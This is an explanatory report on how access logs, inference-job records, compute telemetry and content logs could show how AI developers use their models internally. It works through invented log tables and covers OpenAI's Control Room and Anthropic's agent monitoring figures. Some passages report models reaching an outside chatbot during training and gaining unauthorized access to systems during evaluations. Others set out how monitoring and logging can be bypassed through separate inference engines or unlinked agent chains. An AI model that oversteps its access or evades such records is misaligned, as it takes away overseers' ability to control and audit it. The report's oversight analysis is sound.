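# Audit trails and compute telemetry as evidence of how AI developers use their own models

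## Internal use of AI models and the records it leaves

An audit trail is a set of time-ordered records that lets someone other than a system's user reconstruct what the user did. Telemetry is the automatic measurement of quantities such as a computer chip's power draw, memory use and temperature. Large computer installations routinely produce both, and engineers keep them mostly to trace faults, bill customers and find out how intruders got in. The companies that develop the most capable AI models run them in-house, often before anyone outside knows the models exist, and governments have begun to write rules about this internal use. To check whether a company follows those rules, a regulator or auditor has to work from whatever such records the use leaves behind.

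In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that a model running only inside its developer generates none of the signals that a released product does, such as market entry, user reports, outside researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. Outsiders then depend mainly on what the company chooses to disclose. Employees do talk to reporters, but a regulator cannot base enforcement on leaks.

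### What counts as internal use

For record-keeping, internal use means that a developer's staff or automated agents run the developer's own model for the company's work, whether or not the public can also use that model. These agents are programs that let a model take many steps, such as running commands or editing files, with little or no human input in between.

AI developers use their own models for many kinds of work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the infrastructure they all run on. Much of this work contributes to the next model. An agent may write that model's training code, generate its training data or grade its answers. Staff also give these models broad access to other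 systems. OpenAI employees can connect an internally deployed model to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language report on the company's safety policy.

Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview internally for weeks before announcing it. The company's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, dates the first version available for internal use to February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, and even then gave access only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the period as "at least six weeks", which is rightly cautious because the staff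 who carried out the review must have run the model before February 24. The same paper gives about six months for GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The public figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, but it measures how long the outside evaluator METR had access before release, so the internal period may have been longer.

Some models may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Her account relies largely on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility extends to its own use of its models.

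Researchers define internal use differently, and the choice affects which records a checker needs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as internal only while it is available exclusively to its developer. Under that definition, Mythos Preview stopped being an internal deployment on April 7, when partners received it, although Anthropic's staff were still using it for the same work. Delaney and colleagues also include released models if the in-house version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Charnock and colleagues deliberately depart from Stix and colleagues' definition and count any model that does work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. This task-based definition probably matches the risk best, but a checker must already know what staff used a model for to tell whether the definition covers it.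 The broad definition above avoids this problem because it depends only on who ran the model and on whose behalf.

### Tokens, inference and training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the arithmetic that combines them with an input. It processes text in tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. A page of English is several hundred tokens.

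Inference is the running of a finished model to produce output. The inference engine, the software that does this, loads the model's weights onto accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do the heavy arithmetic. It passes the prompt through the weights, then generates the answer one token at a time, with a further pass for each token. This process does not alter the weights. A model that staff have queried a million times is therefore identical to an unused copy, and an investigator cannot learn anything about its use from the model itself.

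Training changes a model's weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A pretraining run typically uses thousands of accelerators, working in step, for weeks. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later and mixes training with inference. The model attempts a task many times, which is inference. A grading program scores the attempts, and a training step then shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. A model in reinforcement learning can thus produce a great deal of output, sometimes using tools, before anyone has decided to deploy it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each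 with its own safeguards. Research and internal deployment are less clearly separated in the records, since both consist largely of requests to an inference engine.

### The path of one request

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a training script for the next model keeps crashing. Companies build different systems to handle such requests and publish few details about them, but the usual sequence is as follows.

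The request begins on the engineer's computer or in a container, a temporary software environment in which the agent runs. The agent's program assembles a prompt from the instruction, the relevant files and standing directions called the system prompt, and attaches a credential that identifies the caller. If the agent runs under a shared service account, every later record will show that account and not a person. The record at this stage is a local session history, which is often the fullest account of what the engineer wanted. It is also the easiest to lose, because the engineer can delete it and a container's files are normally lost when it shuts down. One instruction also leads to many requests, since the agent sends a new one after each command it runs and may start other agents that do the same.

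Next the request reaches a service that checks whether the caller may use the model. This step creates the access log, which records who or what had permission to reach a model, and when. The developer's security staff normally hold the log and have their own reason to preserve it, since they will want it after any break-in.

OpenAI described a real system of this kind, called Control Room, in the autumn of 2026. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, every research workload must register and obtain a unique job identifier, and a workload in which the model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. The workload sends its identifier with each request for output, and the inference engine generates output only after checking with Control Room that the job is still authorized.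 Once a researcher or a monitoring system revokes the authorization, the engine refuses further requests, even if the workload itself is still running. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* gives as background a September incident in which a model in training reached an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff stopped it by hand.

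OpenAI built Control Room to halt jobs. Because its registry gives every job an identifier and links every agentic job to an approval, it could also serve as the basis of an audit trail, though with some gaps. Each identifier covers a whole job, which may send a very large number of requests. The engines also use stored copies of recent permissions to cope with the traffic, which means a stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect. Requests covered by a stored permission presumably never reach the central service, so a count of requests would have to come from the engines.

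A more serious gap arises if someone avoids the service altogether. A person with a copy of the weights and some spare accelerators can start a second engine that never contacts it, and the access log will omit the most important use even though every entry is accurate. OpenAI seems aware of this. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, states that the company continually checks for models running outside Control Room. It also states that a failure of Control Room blocks all requests until the service recovers, which already applies to frontier research and is due to extend to the rest. These are the company's own claims, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent results on the system's performance or figures on how often it has stopped a job.

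Once a request is permitted, a scheduler assigns it to a group of accelerators that already hold the right model, usually in a batch with other callers' requests because the chips work most efficiently on many at once. This step creates the inference-job record, which lists the model version, the caller, the time, the number of tokens and the chips used. These facts about a request, without its text, are metadata. The team that runs the serving infrastructure holds them and uses them to plan capacity and divide costs between departments. Those purposes require only totals, so operators commonly discard the individual entries after a while. A retention period, the time for which a rule or policy requires a company to keep a record, would prevent this. Kwon and Casper describe outside customers' access as tiered, metered and logged. A company has good reason to keep detailed records of customers'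 use, because a customer may dispute an invoice, but it has much less reason to keep them for its own engineers' use.

The accelerators then do the arithmetic, and sensors on and around them measure power, memory use and temperature, often every few seconds. Whoever operates the data center holds this telemetry. If the developer rents its chips from a compute provider, a company that owns data centers and rents out the machines in them, a copy may exist outside the developer's control. This is true of almost no other record on the path. Operators tend to average or overwrite the fine-grained readings quickly because old readings are rarely needed. The readings contain no names or text, and batching makes them even harder to trace to one caller, since the power a chip draws in a given second may serve dozens of callers. Some accelerators can also issue an attestation, a signed statement from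 the hardware about what software it is running.

When the output returns to the agent, the developer may save the prompt, the answer, the model's reasoning and its tool calls in a content log, or save none of them. There are good reasons not to keep this text, since it takes up space and contains trade secrets and sometimes personal data, but text that was never stored cannot be recovered later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Mythos Preview, states that the company logs all of the model's attempts during reinforcement learning and most of those during evaluations, so that staff can investigate afterwards "absent tampering". A checker would want to know which evaluation attempts are not logged. Tampering by the model itself is also a concern, because Anthropic's staff use Mythos Preview extensively as an autonomous agent on the company's own systems, though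 without permission to manage access controls.

The agent meanwhile acts on the model's answer. It runs a command, changes a file in the code repository, and perhaps posts a message to the engineer. Each action can leave a trace in another system with its own log and administrators, so someone trying to conceal the episode would have to remove the traces from every system. These traces are durable evidence that something happened, but they can be linked to a particular model request only if the agent passed along the request's identifier, and many tools have no field for one.

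Almost every record on this path is held by the company whose conduct it documents, and an administrator with sufficient rights can usually edit or delete it. A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect later changes to its entries, but it doesn't help if an entry was never written.

### Who, for what and how much

A checker with access to these records may ask who used which model, for what, and how much. To establish who, the checker needs an access log whose credentials can be traced to a person, or to an agent for which a person is responsible. Identifying the model is often harder than it sounds. Anthropic took different snapshots of Mythos Preview during training and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards, so the name alone could refer to several sets of weights that behave differently. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems tend to change continuously, because no release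 schedule or customer base forces a developer to keep a version fixed. A useful record therefore has to identify the exact weights, and preferably the system prompt and tools as well, since internal users can sometimes change both.

To establish what a model was used for, a checker needs either the text of the exchange or a reliable description of the task recorded at the time. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the kinds of task their internal models perform, whether those models typically run without human steering for seconds or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Data center instruments cannot supply any of this information. If a request for a routine software test and a request for a working cyberattack are the same length and go to the same model, they occupy the same chips for about the same time and draw about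 the same power.

People other than the developer can check how much computation it does, because computation takes chips, time and electricity, all of which they can measure. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal inference goes to internally deployed models, in tokens, chip-hours or units of arithmetic, averaged over a month. A checker can compare that figure with the physical capacity of the developer's data centers. Compute accounting compares all the compute a developer declares with what its chips could have done or did do. It can expose a large amount of undeclared work without any access to logs, but power readings reveal training more readily than inference, and a small amount of use would fall within the margin of error.

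These records could be used to check compliance with four kinds of rules. Some rules require approval before internal use begins, and if the access log is complete, comparing the date of its first entry with the approval date nearly settles whether the developer complied. Others restrict who may use a model or what they may use it for; Charnock and colleagues give unsupervised access to customer data as an example of a use that a developer might prohibit. A third kind requires monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it now monitors all internal uses involving tools, and a checker could test that claim by matching the list of tool-using requests against the list of those that a monitor examined. The fourth kind requires truthful reporting, which is relevant because recent laws in California and New York call for developers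 to provide periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly confirm what such a report contains without access to the models and the surrounding infrastructure. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can be held against its author later, but that deterrent works only if there is something to compare the report with.

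## Access logs and inference-job records

A checker has to read the access log and the inference-job record together to find out who used a model and how much. An account can have permission to use a model without ever sending a request, and a job record often lists only an account, not the person using it.

### What the two records should contain

A good access log records every attempt to reach a model. Each entry should give the time, the credential the caller presented, the person responsible for that credential, the exact weights, whether the service allowed or refused the request, the approval the request relied on, and a job identifier. The best way to identify the weights is with a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. The log should include refusals because without them a checker can't tell whether the control has ever stopped anyone.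 It should also include changes to permissions. Otherwise a checker could see an entry marked "allowed" without knowing that an administrator had granted the access an hour earlier and withdrawn it afterwards.

In the invented example below, a developer has a released model, A, and an unreleased one, B. The developer's safety committee approved B for internal use at 09:00 on March 12. An earlier approval, E-118, had permitted only testing.

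| Time | Credential | Responsible person | Weights | Decision | Approval | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9, 14:02 | lind | Lind | B, snapshot 3 | refused | none | none |
| March 10, 22:47 | eval-service | blank | B, snapshot 3 | allowed | E-118 (testing) | 501 |
| March 12, 10:15 | weir | Weir | B, snapshot 3 | allowed | U-40 (internal use) | 502 |
| March 12, 10:31 | agent-77 | Weir | B, snapshot 3 | allowed | U-40 (internal use) | 503 |

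An inference-job record should carry the same job identifier, so that a checker can match it to the access log. It should also give the parent job if an agent started this one, the start time, the weights, whether the caller was internal or a customer, the stated purpose and the number of tokens. The last field is accelerator-hours, the number of accelerators multiplied by the hours for which the job occupied them. An engine that serves many callers in one batch has to divide those hours between them by some rule, for example in proportion to tokens, and the developer should document the rule. These are the matching records for the same invented company, with one batch of customers' requests added:

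| Job | Parent | Started | Weights | Caller | Purpose | Input tokens | Output tokens | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | none | March 10, 22:48 | B, snapshot 3 | internal | testing | 12 million | 3 million | 50 |
| 502 | none | March 12, 10:15 | B, snapshot 3 | internal | coding | 2 million | 0.5 million | 8 |
| 503 | 502 | March 12, 10:31 | B, snapshot 3 | internal | coding | 6 million | 1.5 million | 22 |
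| 504 | none | March 12, 11:00 | A, final | customer | blank | 60 million | 15 million | 120 |

### Three checks on the example

Suppose the checker wants to know whether anyone used model B before the committee approved it. She finds the earliest allowed entry for any snapshot of B and compares its time with the approval time. She includes every snapshot because searching only for the approved one could miss earlier use. Lind's request on March 9 doesn't count because the service refused it. The earliest allowed entry is from 22:47 on March 10, 34 hours and 13 minutes before the approval. The record of job 501 shows that the model ran and processed 15 million tokens.

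Whether this broke the rule depends on what E-118 covers. If the approved tests need about 5 million tokens, the other 10 million need an explanation. It may be innocent; for example, staff may have repeated a test run that crashed. The checker can't tell from the numbers alone and would have to ask for the test results or the stored text.

Next she wants to know who was responsible for each job. Job 503 traces back to Weir, who started its parent, job 502. Job 501 ran under a shared account, and nobody filled in the field for a person. She could ask who held the account's key on March 10 and compare that list with that evening's remote-login records, which might leave one name or a dozen. The company could have avoided the problem by making its access service reject any request without a person's name.

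Finally, she checks what share of the inference was internal. The answer depends on the unit. Jobs 501 to 503 used 25 million of the 100 million tokens (25%) but 80 of the 200 accelerator-hours (40%), because in this example B takes more computation per token than A. Charnock and colleagues leave the choice of unit open in the disclosure they propose. A rule should specify the unit, because otherwise a developer could pick whichever one gives the more favorable figure.

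Token counts also exaggerate the computation that agents use if they combine cached and uncached tokens. An agent typically resends its whole history with each step, and the inference engine avoids most of the repeated work by caching intermediate results. Cached tokens therefore take much less computation than uncached ones.

A missing job distorts the result more than the choice of unit does. If job 501 had left no record, the internal share would fall to 12% of tokens or 20% of accelerator-hours, and nothing in the remaining entries would look wrong. The company also has to decide whom it counts as internal. Contractors, outside evaluators who test an unreleased model, and employees who use the public product through ordinary accounts could each be counted as internal or external.

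### What commercial services already record

Companies that sell access to models collect much of this information about their customers' requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what they offer as part of a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates each mechanism as deployable now, near-term (roughly two to three years), in need of research (five to ten years) or speculative. The evidence comes from academic papers and from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's product documentation as of May 22, 2026, with Amazon's examined in less depth. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

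"Deployable" here means only that at least one major provider runs the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on the results. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms meet that standard. The table lists the six monitoring mechanisms, with Ansari's separate judgment of how each would hold up against twelve kinds of adversary. The adversaries combine three levels of capability with four roles (developer, deployer, end user, and someone who fine-tunes a model or builds on it), though not every combination applies to every mechanism.

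| Monitoring mechanism | Readiness | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting for each request | deployable | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Accounting for reasoning and cached tokens | deployable | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Region that served the request | deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Account identity and request tracing | deployable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Classifying work from a model's internal activity | near-term | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
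| Power and cost of each request | speculative | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic returns separate token counts for input, output, cache writes, cache reads, and the reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI also reports reasoning tokens separately. This matters for internal use because a model may reason at length to produce a short answer, and a count of visible output would leave out most of the tokens it generated.

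Account records vary more. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Google keeps comparable logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models, including Claude Mythos. Google's cloud service always logs administrative actions, but customers must enable the log of who accessed data. Ansari's definition of request tracing includes audit-log access for regulators or auditors, but the logging features the paper cites mainly serve the provider and its customers. In the invented example, an inspector who arrived three months after the event might find that a company with a 30-day limit had already deleted the records she needed.

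Ansari assigned the ratings alone, then asked a second rater to repeat seven of them, chosen at random. They agreed on five. The second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, cryptographic signing of agents' tool calls and monitoring of models' written reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when near misses were penalized lightly and 0.53, a moderate level, when they counted as full disagreements. Ansari acknowledges that seven items are too few to establish much. The ratings for token and account records are probably still reliable, because they depend mostly on whether a documented product exists.

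The judgments about adversaries are harder to verify because they come from analysis, not attempts to defeat the systems. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a high-capability state-level deployer (a government or government-backed body that runs the model itself). Most AI developers are not in that category, but the paper also concludes that the readiness ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates, and under internal use the deployer is the company under investigation. A provider's meter works well against customers who want to hide usage because the provider controls it, but a developer that wants to hide its own usage also controls the meter.

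### Why customer billing does not cover internal use

A developer can bill every account correctly and still know little about how its own staff use its models. Four gaps account for most of this missing information.

Shared service accounts are the most familiar reason that access logs don't show who started a job. Engineers set them up for automated systems such as a nightly test run, and dozens of people may be able to start work through one of them. The access service correctly identifies the account, and finance needs only the department. The remedy is to record with each request the name of the person it runs for, and to replace permanent keys with short-lived ones issued to individuals. For scheduled jobs that run unattended, the company has to name an owner and update the name when people change teams.

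When agents start other agents, it becomes even harder to trace their work to a person. If an agent starts five others and each of those starts five more, the company has 31 agents at work, though a person asked for only one. Parent identifiers can connect them, but if one agent fails to pass its identifier on, the agents below it can't be linked to a person through those identifiers. An agent can also set another to work by leaving a file or a message, in which case there may be no parent identifier to pass. The technology for proving such chains is immature. Ansari considered a mechanism called "intent-verified delegation chains" but left it out because it had at most one academic source and no vendor offered it. Two of the three vendors that Ansari studied closely offer some form of authentication for tool calls and agent traces, but outsiders can't yet verify it independently.

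Research jobs often bypass the billing system because a researcher may load a checkpoint directly onto accelerators she has reserved. Even when this work is routine and authorized, it leaves no token count and no entry in the model's access log, as with any use of a separate engine.

Two other records can partly fill this gap. The storage system can log each read of the weights, and the scheduler that allocates accelerators records who reserved them and for how long. A checker could require every read of a restricted checkpoint to match a registered job. But one read can support weeks of inference, and the scheduler's record doesn't show whether a job was generating output or training. The company could also require all such work to go through a common engine, as OpenAI's Control Room does for the research workloads it covers, though this would make work somewhat harder for researchers who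 need unusual setups.

Billing doesn't require a record of what each request was for. A department code is a poor substitute, since a safety team may write ordinary infrastructure code and a product team may generate training data for the next model. Companies can ask staff to choose a purpose from a list, but people in a hurry tend to accept the default, and an agent may move from one purpose to another within an hour. Ansari's near-term mechanism would classify requests by which parts of the model they activate, in models built so that different inputs use different parts. At best it could separate broad types of work, such as coding and recalling facts, but it couldn't distinguish code for a safety test from code for a training run.

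Someone inside the company has to look for gaps in these records. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose auditors who report directly to the board. The auditors would examine access controls on unreleased models and test whether logging captures the relevant interactions in live systems. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary IT audit skills to transfer well to this work, and its findings to go out of date more slowly than tests of the models. An auditor could start a few harmless jobs by every known route and see which ones appear in the records. This would reveal accidental omissions, but it would be less effective at catching deliberate ones by managers who knew which jobs were the auditor's.

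### Compute by purpose, and Anthropic's published figures

Several proposals would have developers report how they use compute, even though the underlying records are incomplete. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research and development. One is the distribution of compute across research activities. The reasoning is that a company that hands research to AI agents will probably use a larger share of its compute for internal inference, so a rise in that share would be a sign of automation.

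The paper describes this metric as relatively straightforward for companies to track, but says that systems to classify compute use still need to be developed. The second point seems more important, because job records seldom include a reliable purpose. The paper suggests that governments collect the figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Charnock and colleagues explain that developers would want this because a breakdown could alert competitors to a new pretraining run, and news of a large shift towards internal use could push them to speed up their own. The share is also ambiguous by itself, because it would rise if a developer finished a large training run and gave the idle accelerators to its agents, or if customers left.

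Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, gives figures of this general kind. It reports how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models perform, how the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. The headline figure comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

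According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of it had reached AL5.

The index is based on internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation. People describe what they are trying to do in these records, which is an advantage over job records, but the records don't measure how much a model ran. The 26% is therefore a share of work as described, and a checker can't compare it directly with tokens or accelerator-hours.

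Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so Claude was judging how much Claude had done, from documents that agents may partly have written. The ratings could overstate Claude's share where a person planned the work in a conversation nobody wrote down, or understate it where agents' work left no message. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work as a risk, along with the lack of a standard method. People outside the company could test the ratings by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data, with validation by third parties.

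The agent figures probably rest on records closer to those described in this section. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and it counted more than 1 billion decisions by such agents that month. A monitor examines every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in all. To produce these numbers, Anthropic must at least have kept running totals from the platform and the monitor.

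If the billion decisions all came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds around the clock, which is plausible for software that runs commands and waits for results. A second monitoring system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff see about 50. Business Today reports a flagging rate of one or two per 1,000, so the system must process roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. This suggests that the company keeps very extensive records of its agents, at least for a time.

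These checks show that the figures are consistent, but not that they are complete. A count for the most-used platform leaves out agents running elsewhere and scripts that load weights directly. The claim that "every action passes through the monitor" likewise covers only the actions the platform handles. To test it, a checker would need to compare the monitor's records with an independent list of agents' actions, such as one from the code repository.

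Anthropic's compute figures are the closest to what Chan and colleagues propose, although they cover much less. In the week of July 13 to 20, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development went to safety work. Within the AI-driven part of that research and development, the share was about 12%. Calculating these shares must have required sorting jobs by purpose. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj notes Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much compute. One week is also a small sample, in which a single large training run could change the total considerably.

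Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, so that they can monitor metrics like these. This access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on non-public information from the company, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

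## Logging metadata or logging content

Even complete job records don't show what anyone asked a model to do. Whether a regulator needs to know that depends on the rule it is enforcing. Logged content is much more sensitive than metadata because it contains the company's research plans and its staff's unguarded remarks, so a regulator should ask for it only where metadata is not enough.

### Which rules need the text

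The table lists six rules that a regulator, or a company's own safety committee, might set for an unreleased model X. "Neither" means that a checker can use records from outside the systems that run the model.

| Rule | Evidence needed | How a checker would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved staff may use model X | Metadata | Compare the people in the access log with the approved list |
| Software must monitor every agent session | Metadata | Match the sessions in the job records with those in the monitor's records |
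| Internal use of model X may not exceed a monthly limit in accelerator-hours | Metadata | Add up the job records |
| Agents may not work on training code unsupervised | Content | Read sessions to see what the agent worked on and whether a person directed it |
| Nobody may use model X to write cyberattacks outside approved tests | Content | Read prompts, outputs and tool calls |
| A named person must approve each change to the training code before it takes effect | Neither | Look up the author and approver of each change in the code repository |

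Metadata can't fully check even the rules it is suited to. If an intruder steals an approved employee's key, the access log will show an approved employee. Anthropic has seen this kind of misuse among its business customers, and as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains, requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Metadata may still reveal the theft, for instance through a sudden jump in volume or activity at odd hours. For the monitoring rule, matching the two lists proves that a monitor processed each session. A monitor that passes everything would produce the same match as a careful one, so the checker would need some of the text to find out whether the monitor works.

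The fourth and sixth rules have nearly the same aim, but only the fourth requires anyone to read staff's sessions. A regulator can often avoid asking for text by writing the rule around an act that leaves its own record, such as an approval. But a rule written this way can miss conduct it was meant to catch. An agent could write and run training code on a spare machine without submitting it to the repository, and a person could approve changes without reading them (although 200 approvals in an hour would show up in the timestamps). Rules about purpose, like the ban on writing cyberattacks, can't be reworded this way.

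Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations. In a follow-up letter that year, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked what period, models and types of evaluation the company's review of 141,006 runs had covered. Anthropic could answer that from metadata. The office also asked for the task prompts and for what the models' reasoning traces showed, which Anthropic could provide only if it had stored the text.

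### What it would cost to keep the text

The 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform give a realistic scale for a calculation. Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens a second, day and night, and each token takes up 4 bytes as plain text. Together they produce

30,000 × 50 × 4 = 6 million bytes a second,

which over the 86,400 seconds in a day comes to 518 billion bytes, or about 0.5 terabytes. Thirty days of this text would take up about 16 terabytes and fit on one large hard drive. A year's would take up 189 terabytes.

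Some of these assumptions are too high, because agents spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish and compression shrinks plain text considerably. Others are too low, because the calculation covers only the text that agents write on one platform. It leaves out the files and command results that they read, which could be several times longer, as well as images and the output that models produce during reinforcement learning.

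The largest omission is the history that agents re-send at every step. If each agent took a step every 80 seconds and sent 100,000 tokens of history each time, a log that stored every request in full would grow by about 13 terabytes a day, 25 times as much. The log can avoid this repetition by storing each new piece of text once and recording which earlier pieces each request included.

At an assumed $25 per terabyte per month, roughly the price of ordinary cloud storage, keeping a full year of the agents' text would cost about $4,700 a month, and even the wasteful method would cost about $118,000. A company that can afford to run 30,000 agents should be able to afford either. Anthropic has estimated a similar cost for its customers, some of whom now store their own prompts and outputs for safety monitoring. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced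 AI*, reports that Anthropic expects the fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers pay for cloud storage.

Reading the text costs far more than storing it. The agents in the example write about 130 billion tokens a day. If a monitoring model read all of them at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would cost $130,000 a day. The cost of storage is therefore not a serious objection to logging content, but the cost of review is a good reason to read only part of the logs. Metadata takes up even less space. At one kilobyte per request, the same agents would generate about 32 gigabytes a day, or 12 terabytes a year.

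### Objections to keeping the text

Companies worry most visibly about trade secrets. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' text for its most capable models. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an anonymous adviser who said that many of these customers had an "almost allergic reaction". Some executives feared that their know-how would leak to competitors, or that AI developers would use it to build rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they do not train on enterprise customers' data.

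This objection changes when the text belongs to the developer, which already holds its own secrets and keeps much of what its agents write in its code repository. Keeping the text discloses nothing to anyone new until an outsider reads it. An inspector who read a week of research sessions could learn a great deal that a competitor would pay for, and she would still know it if she later changed jobs. The developer could limit the exposure by having her read on its premises, take no copies, and open only sessions selected using metadata. Because access can be restricted in these ways, the risk of exposure is a poor reason to delete the logs.

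The objection about staff privacy is harder to answer. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring training runs, directly affects users' privacy, and that the law lags behind the technology. European data-protection law requires employers to justify the personal data they collect and to delete it when the justification ends. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. A rule requiring developers to keep every word would have to comply with these laws or expressly override them.

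Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes workable safeguards that the company applies to its customers' text. By default no employee can read it. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example when automated systems flag something, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. A developer could protect its own staff's text in the same way. It could also log people's chats less fully than agents' sessions. A person might type 3,000 words to a model in a working day, and an agent writing at the rate assumed above produces that much in under two minutes. Most of the text a checker would want was not written by a person, although a session usually begins with a person's instruction, which may be the most revealing part.

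Logs are also a target for theft. Transcripts of cybersecurity tests may contain working attacks, and agents' transcripts may include passwords. Because engineers often use logs for debugging, more people may have access to them than to a model's weights. A company can use software that removes passwords before writing an entry, store the encryption keys separately from the text, and delete the text on schedule. Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and could do the same for its internal logs. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and the risk grows with every month of text a company keeps.

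Finally, researchers may stop speaking freely with models. A researcher who suspects that a colleague's safety test is flawed may not talk it through with a model before raising it if her managers can read the conversation. Someone drafting a complaint about the company would have more reason to be careful. The effect is hard to measure because the conversations that people avoid leave no record. It could also harm the audit trail, since staff might move to personal accounts or to models on their own machines. However, staff at these companies already discuss their work on Slack and in code reviews, which their employers store. Much of the fear is probably about who reads the text and for what purpose. A company could address this by keeping managers out of the logs and forbidding their use in performance reviews, but staff would have to believe that it would follow those rules.

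### Ways to keep less

The simplest compromise is to delete text early and keep metadata for years, such as 30 days for internal text and three years for metadata. Commercial services already treat the two differently. OpenAI's developer documentation separates customer content from "system data", which includes usage statistics and billing information, and its rules on where data must be stored apply only to the content. Deletion would have to stop whenever an inquiry began, or the company could wait for the evidence to expire. Any short retention period still risks losing text that is needed later, because companies often discover problems late.

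Instead of the text, a company could store labels that a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, assigns to each session, such as "biology, high risk" or "training code". Labels reveal little and take up almost no space, but they depend on the classifier having worked at the time. In 2026, Anthropic learned that the labels had been turned off in one of its systems. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people used the system to give feedback on the company's models. Someone had turned off blocking with a setting meant for internal testing, which also turned off the labels. Conversations that should have raised an alarm therefore left no label to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months.

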